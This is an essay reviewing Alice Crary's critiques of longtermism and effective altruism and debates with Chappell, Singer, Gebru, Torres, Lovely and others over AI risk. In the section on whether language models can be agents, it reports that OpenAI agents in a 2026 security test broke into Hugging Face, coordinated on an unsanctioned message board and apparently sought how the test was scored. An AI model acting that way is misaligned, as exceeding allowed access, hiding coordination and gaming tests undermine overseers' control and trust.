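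Crary also leaves out the longtermists' argument about money. They consider what an additional dollar or career would achieve, which depends on how much others are already doing as well as on the size of the problem. 80,000 Hours puts spending on climate change at over $640 billion a year and considers it far less neglected than the other problems it prioritises, including AI. Someone could therefore consider climate change a terrible injustice, want governments to spend much more on it, and still give to work on AI because so few others do. Crary might reply that little of the $640 billion goes to the movements for social change that she thinks necessary. But that would be an argument for funding those movements, and it would require the kind of comparison between uses of money that she distrusts.

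Other critics have challenged the ranking more directly. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, another forum post, argues from longtermist premises that warming could do lasting damage to human survival and to the length and quality of people's lives. James Fodor, in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argues that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are much less dangerous than Ord believes. Crary doesn't need such arguments if she rejects ranking by extinction risk altogether. But she also says that the environment should be more prominent "even within" Ord's and MacAskill's own programme. To show that, she would have to say where their estimates go wrong.

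### The charge of racism

Crary finds "a racist strain in longtermist thinking", mainly because of how longtermists treat climate change. She argues that they rank its harms as less urgent, though those harms fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups, who are vulnerable because of long histories of injustice. She says her objections are not fundamentally about the white men at an elite university who founded the movement, or about an anti-Black email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023, in terms she also considers racist.

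This charge concerns effects, so it can be true even if no longtermist dislikes anyone. But longtermist reasoning would also give low priority to a disaster that killed only rich white Europeans. Crary has found indifference to who suffers and why, which she considers a fault in itself because it hides the injustice behind the suffering. A reader who rejects the composite critique will see a disagreement about priorities whose harms fall unequally, and may still think those harms deserve more attention than Ord and MacAskill give them.

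Crary's most damaging example is a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when she wrote. Beckstead reasoned that people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive, so saving one of them does more for the distant future. The New Republic quotes him as saying he now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, all else being equal.

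Beckstead later added a note to the thesis denying that "lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable" and saying that it is generally best for public health to prioritise worse-off countries. Crary reports this in her own notes, but objects that he hasn't disavowed the reasoning. Balwit adds that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. If saving a life in a rich country cost a hundred times as much, it would have to do over a hundred times as much for the future before Beckstead's argument favoured it. She also notes that while writing the thesis, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty from a student income of about $20,000 a year.

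So Beckstead did not recommend that donors abandon the poor, but Crary's objection to the reasoning still stands. A person's productivity depends heavily on where they were born, and countries are rich or poor partly because of conquest and colonial rule. Counting productivity in favour of saving someone therefore disadvantages the victims of that injustice a second time. According to the New Republic, Hilary Greaves has also acknowledged that longtermism can count against moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor.

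Crary's last objection is to longtermist support for human enhancement, which reminds her of twentieth-century eugenics. She quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a "transformative change of human biological nature" may be key to avoiding catastrophe, and Ord's warning that preserving humanity as it is could squander its legacy. Neither passage mentions race or coercion, so the comparison is weak. A stronger example would have been Bostrom's worry about "dysgenic pressures" (a fall in the population's intelligence), which the New Republic reported, since that idea does come from eugenics. However, Balwit denies that longtermists have to be transhumanists.

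### Donors as saviours

Crary first objects that longtermist philanthropy is unaccountable. Estimates of the money pledged to effective altruism ranged from $30 billion (MacAskill, 2022) to $46 billion (Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, 2021). She argues that large foundations can decide what counts as good and reshape public life accordingly, and voters can't remove them. Tax exemptions also take money that the public could have spent as it chose. Crary borrows this criticism from Joanne Barkan, who made it in Dissent in 2013 about the Gates Foundation and other large charities.

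Crary then argues that longtermism appeals to the very rich because it leaves the source of their wealth unexamined and lets them see their success as proof that they are the ones to save the world. She accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, but doesn't think this is a defence.

The complaint about accountability doesn't depend on longtermism being false. Even if Ord's estimates were exactly right, it would be undemocratic for a few billionaires to decide how the world responds to them. The complaint therefore applies equally to a billionaire who funds Indigenous land rights, so it isn't specific to longtermism.

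Crary's claim that longtermism flatters billionaires supports a charge of ideology only if longtermism also misleads people, and to show that it does, she relies on her argument against detached moral reasoning. If that argument fails, she has explained why longtermism is popular with billionaires but given no reason to reject it. She also says that longtermism hastens the hazards it is meant to prevent, but in the essay she doesn't trace how any longtermist grant has done so. She says more about this in her later work on AI companies.

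Chappell defends billionaire philanthropy by arguing that, since billionaires exist, it is better that they spend their money helping people effectively. He adds that anyone who thinks so can also campaign for a more equal economy. If billionaires' giving did more harm than good, he says, effective altruists should advise them to donate to the US Treasury, but he doubts that many critics believe this. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that billionaires have no moral right to dispose of illegitimate fortunes as they please. Chappell uses her argument to support his own case, saying that if she is right, billionaires may have a duty to give in the best way possible, whatever their personal whims.

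This is convincing as advice to a billionaire. But much of Crary's concern is whether relying on a few very rich donors distorts effective altruist organisations, a question Chappell sets aside as beyond the scope of his paper. An organisation that depends on a technology fortune has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass its donor, even if it spends the money well.

### Who gets moral cover

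In her foreword to the volume Crary edited with Adams and Gruen, Srinivasan writes that political critique should look at the effects movements have as well as what they say about themselves. Chappell accepts this test and applies it to the critics. They say effective altruism gives "moral cover" to the wealthy, and he answers that denouncing it gives moral cover to comfortable people who would rather not donate or rethink their careers.

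Chappell thinks this kind of criticism leads to deaths. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that about $5,000 given to its top choices saves a child's life. By his reasoning, a critic who dissuades one person from earning to give, and so from donating an extra $50,000 a year, is responsible for about ten deaths a year. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation aligned with effective altruism, passed $350 million to GiveWell in 2022, enough at that rate to save 70,000 children. Chappell concludes that the movement's political opponents have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children".

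He criticises Crary and her colleagues for failing to show that effective altruism does more harm than good, but he offers no evidence that anyone has stopped giving because of them. He also compares suppressing effective altruist principles for political reasons to telling a "noble lie", which assumes that the principles are true. Crary thinks the principles are false, so she isn't asking anyone to hide a truth.

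His arithmetic is a fair warning to anyone whose criticism might reduce donations for malaria nets, including Crary, who criticises effective altruism as a whole. It is much less useful as a defence of longtermism, because at $5,000 a life, a donor who moves $50,000 a year from GiveWell's charities to AI research also lets ten children die each year. Chappell says the movement's more speculative causes are widely judged to do even more good in expectation, but that judgement depends on the estimates and the view of future lives that Crary disputes.

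## Crary and other left critics on the AI industry, 2024 to 2026

### The debate with Singer

Crary debated Peter Singer about effective altruism on 10 July 2024 for Open to Debate, an American radio programme. They spent most of the hour on randomised trials, bed nets and cage-free eggs. Longtermism was the last of the four objections in Crary's opening statement. In the transcript, Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, she says that the movement began with extreme poverty and animal suffering but lost this focus when prominent members turned to the wellbeing of trillions of imagined people. She says this priority "might justify almost any means, however terrible". She adds that longtermism's funders are rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all or most domains, while calling it a leading threat to humanity,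 so longtermists pay for research to protect people from their own funders' products. In the prepared text that Crary (2024) posted as *Open to Debate*, she also compares longtermists to twentieth-century dictators, but she left this comparison out on air.

Singer said little in defense of longtermism. He listed human survival among the things effective altruists work for, and said that nothing in their ideas rules out "moonshots", projects with a small chance of an enormous benefit. He added that he didn't support everything they spend money on. Nobody asked him whether preventing extinction should come before preventing malaria, so the debate added little on longtermism.

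Chappell, who asked both debaters a question, posted his impressions the next day in a forum thread, *'Open to Debate' Singer/Crary EA debate* (2024). He complained that whenever Singer said something sensible, Crary replied that it wasn't really effective altruism. The transcript supports his complaint. He had also asked whether she worried that her advocacy might reduce effective giving, and she answered that the question assumed too narrow an idea of effectiveness. Her answer avoids the question, because fewer bed nets would mean more dead children however one defines effectiveness. But Chappell is careless too. He puts "abolished" in quotation marks where Crary said "abandoned", and he takes her to believe that moral sensitivity lets people "just see" that her friends deserve funding, although in 2021 she insisted that such perceptions can be wrong.

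*Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, a longer attack posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Crary is inconsistent. She says that effective altruists trust only what randomised trials can measure, but also that they fund longtermist projects, which no trial could measure. Her deeper complaint, that both kinds of work add up wellbeing from a detached standpoint, avoids this problem. In the debate, though, she described the movement mostly by its use of trials.

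The post also argues that critics should judge longtermists by what they do. It compares them to the founders of the Red Cross, who were Christians and probably believed in eternal damnation, which nobody holds against the Red Cross. But longtermists choose their projects because of their beliefs, so the comparison doesn't work. The post lists helping to found the AI company Anthropic and developing a training technique behind ChatGPT among longtermists' good deeds, but Crary would count both as harms. One commenter complained that the author had "found a strawperson to beat up on" and should have tried to understand why Crary thinks as she does. Another comment said it would be fairly easy to argue that effective altruists helped start the current AI arms race.

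### A new history of longtermism

Crary opened the 2023 essay by calling longtermism "an outgrowth" of effective altruism. She reversed the order in three 2026 talks, at the Oxford Union on 5 March, the New School on 11 March and a Dutch event on technology and democracy on 17 April. The New School lecture, which Public Seminar (2026) published in part, has the fullest account.

In April, Crary concluded that longtermism "comes before not after EA" (effective altruism). The history starts with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. As a graduate student, Bostrom joined the email list of a transhumanist group called the Extropians. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, and in 2003 published "Astronomical Waste", which makes reducing such risks the top moral priority.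 Ord was working with him by 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was also on the Extropian list. He started two blogs on how to reason better, partly so that some people would be clever enough to control intelligent machines, and he used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement adopted it.

She credits the idea to Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her best evidence comes from old fundraising appeals. In 2002 the Singularity Institute, which promoted Yudkowsky's work, asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, argued that his cause would add more healthy years of life than feeding the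 starving would. Ord and MacAskill soon applied the same kind of reasoning to malaria. Gleiberman also quotes a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to win public support by concentrating on the safety of new technologies.

This evidence shows that longtermist ideas are older than effective altruism and that Ord knew people who held them, but not that effective altruism came from those ideas. Crary's claim that Ord "would have been aware" of the link between Yudkowsky's circle and doing good effectively is an inference. "Trojan horse" implies an intention to deceive, which the appeals can't prove. Bostrom's influence is also compatible with Singer's, and health economists were counting healthy years long before de Grey did.

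In 2023 Crary said that longtermism inherited its uncritical attitude to institutions from effective altruism. That is hard to maintain under the new history, in which effective altruism grew out of longtermism. She can still say that both got the attitude from utilitarianism. A doctrine's origin matters to a charge of ideology, which depends partly on whom the doctrine suited, but it doesn't settle whether the doctrine is true.

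### Doomers, accelerationists and AI ethics

By 2026 Crary saw the AI industry as the main beneficiary of longtermism, whose proponents had listed AI as one danger among several in 2023. Speaking at the Oxford Union for the motion *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), she compared AI companies that offer to save humanity with oil companies that advertise their concern for polar bears. She argued that longtermism helps two rival camps, the "doomers", who fear that AGI could kill everyone, and the "accelerationists", who want it as fast as possible. Both can present AGI as humanity's greatest enterprise, which makes biased algorithms, stolen intellectual property, exploited workers in the global South and environmental damage seem minor by comparison. In the lecture she cited projections that AI companies will use more water than Denmark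 by 2027, and by 2030 about as much energy as Japan does now.

"Astronomical Waste" shows how one doctrine might serve both camps. As Gleiberman quotes it, settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10<sup>29</sup> human lives. An accelerationist could take this as a reason to hurry. Bostrom concludes that people should be careful, because an existential catastrophe would lose all the lives at once. If the settled galaxies would last a billion years, cutting the risk of never reaching them by one percentage point is worth as much as reaching them ten million years sooner. The doctrine therefore supports caution much more strongly than speed, and an accelerationist who accepts this calculation must deny that haste adds any noticeable risk.

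Accelerationists don't always want longtermism's support. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of Crary's examples, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his 2023 manifesto. Crary told the Union that technology companies are backing away from their safety programmes, and the lecture describes a shift towards accelerationism in Donald Trump's second term. If companies can stop talking about saving humanity and keep building AI, they needed the moral cover less than she suggests.

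Her contrast between AI safety and AI ethics has a similar weakness. She defines safety as concern only with the existential risk from a hypothetical rogue AGI, while ethics deals with privacy, bias, fake news, hate speech, exploited labour and energy use. She says that doomers often try to block regulation of these harms, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that they aren't "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. But Hinton was ranking dangers, and Crary gives no example of a law that doomers blocked.

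Some people do hold the attitude she describes. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely 2024), a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying that some people who work on long-term AI policy tend to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. But it describes Sam Bowman as a researcher who has worked on reducing algorithmic bias and also wants more people to work on safety.

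Crary cites praise from the AI industry's leaders as evidence that longtermism excuses the industry. Elon Musk called "Astronomical Waste" "likely the most important paper ever written", and has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She also cites funding, including $14 million from Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation. Yet in March 2023 that institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Yudkowsky, her extreme example of a doomer, wants AI research halted altogether. An industry looking for an excuse would not choose either position. Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company the same year, which supports her view of Musk more than her view of the institute.

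Lovely has better evidence of harm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with helping the laboratory DeepMind get early funding and with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Lovely's explanation is that readers of Yudkowsky's blogs accepted his claim that AGI would matter more than anything, but paid less attention to his warnings. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone having been insincere, and it fills part of a gap in the 2023 essay, which said that longtermism hastens the dangers it is meant to prevent but didn't trace how.

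Crary's account of AI and democracy doesn't depend on claims about longtermism or AGI. Following the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, she argues that generative AI weakens institutions by letting people's skills decay, cutting decisions short and isolating people from each other. Her example is the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, which brought in systems that displaced expertise and removed decision-making roles held by people. She adds that democracy depends on people having to face each other's points of view. In April, Crary proposed keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and defending the university departments that study society historically and culturally. Someone who expects AGI soon could support these proposals.

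### Allied critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, and Émile Torres agree with most of Crary's account of the history. They call their target TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper on it, they argue that the drive to build AGI descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety "to evade accountability". Torres, a former believer, says in an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's xAI all came out of this movement, but that capitalism is also a big part of the explanation.

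Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which they can develop safety protocols for, instead of trying to build one system that does everything. This is more specific than anything Crary proposes for the technology itself, and someone who fears a rogue AGI could accept it in full. Their historical account is more doubtful. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, warns that AGI sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The warning applies equally to Crary's "doomers", who include both people building AGI and people trying to stop it.

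In More Everything Forever (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that plans to settle space and hopes of runaway machine intelligence rest on bad science and flatter the billionaires who promote them. Crary links to the book in the text of her April talk, and Becker agrees with her about whom the ideas serve. But his scientific objections would also matter to a utilitarian, since lives that can never exist add nothing to the total. They don't affect Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which assumes only that people stay on Earth.

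AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems, is closer to Crary in method but further from her in its conclusions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people discuss AGI as if it were inevitable, although policy could promote or prevent it; that precise-looking estimates hide ignorance; and that seemingly neutral calculations favour values that are easy to count, leaving out dignity and rights. The last criticism closely resembles Crary's objection to the detached standpoint. But Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, and they are willing to use forecasts and numbers alongside rights.

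Their criticism of the estimates is partly mistaken. They say that expected utility theory ideally uses observed frequencies, as with coin flips, and that longtermists substitute experts' opinions. But since the 1950s, decision theorists have had a standard version based on personal degrees of belief. The better complaint is that such beliefs about AI are unstable, and that longtermists may neglect dangers with complicated causes. In the paper's example, human rights abuses weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to deal with an existential threat.

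Loi and colleagues also suggest that companies like to discuss extinction because profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. This overlooks the laws that fear of extinction might produce, such as a pause in training large models, which would cost the companies a great deal.

### Socialists who fear an AI catastrophe

Writing in Jacobin, Garrison Lovely shares this distrust of the companies but reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger. He complains that the left has been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. He cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He also interviewed critics who focus on AI's present harms, including the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini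 and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. He reports that such critics commonly think talk of extinction exaggerates what the products can do and distracts from discrimination and attacks on workers. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his summary of the article for Obsolete, he says this dispute hides a more important one between people trying to make AI profitable and people trying to make it humane.

Lovely's case is that AI companies are racing each other, cutting corners on safety to win customers, and building systems they don't understand. It doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Crary already believes most of this. Someone who expects the companies to damage the climate and exploit workers for profit has little reason to trust them with a machine that they say might escape their control.

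Lovely isn't alone on the left. Current Affairs, which published Torres's attack on longtermism in 2021, later ran Robinson's sympathetic interview with Lovely, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which The Nation co-published, disputes the view that AI is merely a bubble. It argues that the companies are trying to build a machine that replaces human labour, and that the only sure way to prevent this is to stop them.

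### Whether language models can be agents

Crary has another reason for dismissing fears of AGI. People who expect an explosion of machine intelligence assume that language models will begin to improve themselves. In the New School lecture, she argues that self-improvement would require agency, which on "a plausible classic view" includes the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She sees no reason to expect language models to acquire this ability, and calls the belief that it might simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

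This is a respectable account of what makes a person responsible for an action, but risk depends on the less demanding question of whether a system can pursue a goal through many steps, choose its own means and get round obstacles. By 2026 language models could do this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how Anthropic's model Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in eleven days, with one engineer supervising. In a worse case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying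 to find out how the test was scored.

The model got into a system that its testers hadn't meant to open, though nothing in this case shows that it considered whether it should act. Companies deliberately train models to complete tasks by rewarding success, so practical agency doesn't have to emerge mysteriously from text.

Self-improvement doesn't seem to need reflection either. In his summary of the Jacobin article, Lovely describes how an intelligence explosion might begin. AI systems that matched human scientists would be profitable to run, so companies would run many copies, creating an enormous new research workforce. Whether this will happen is uncertain, but it requires skill at research, and the copies could build better systems without asking whether they should.

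Her moral argument holds despite the mistake. Even if AGI were certain to arrive next year, a company would still owe fair wages to the workers who label its data. But without a quick way to dismiss the danger, she loses part of her case that attention to AI catastrophe is a distraction.

### Catastrophe and people now alive

Crary ties the fear of AI catastrophe to a longing for a posthuman future, which gives the impression that anyone who rejects longtermism can stop worrying about AI. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue otherwise in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They apply the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments use for road safety and conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters for the sake of their present citizens.

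Round numbers illustrate the reasoning. The United States has about 340 million people, and its regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. A programme that cut the chance of everyone dying by one in a thousand would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, and would be worth up to $3.4 trillion. If it were only a hundredth as effective, it would still be worth up to $34 billion. This calculation counts only people living in the United States today.

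Shulman and Thornley also share one of Crary's worries. They say the usual longtermist argument goes too far, because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. Cost-benefit analysis justifies much less spending, only as much as is worth the money to present citizens.

Crary would object that this still turns lives into quantities. But people can object to a company gambling with their lives without calculating anything, just as the neighbours of a badly run chemical plant can. The harder problem for Shulman and Thornley is their assumption of a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk, because nobody can reliably measure how much a given law or research programme lowers the risk from AI. If the reduction were one in a billion, the same calculation would justify spending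 only $3.4 million.
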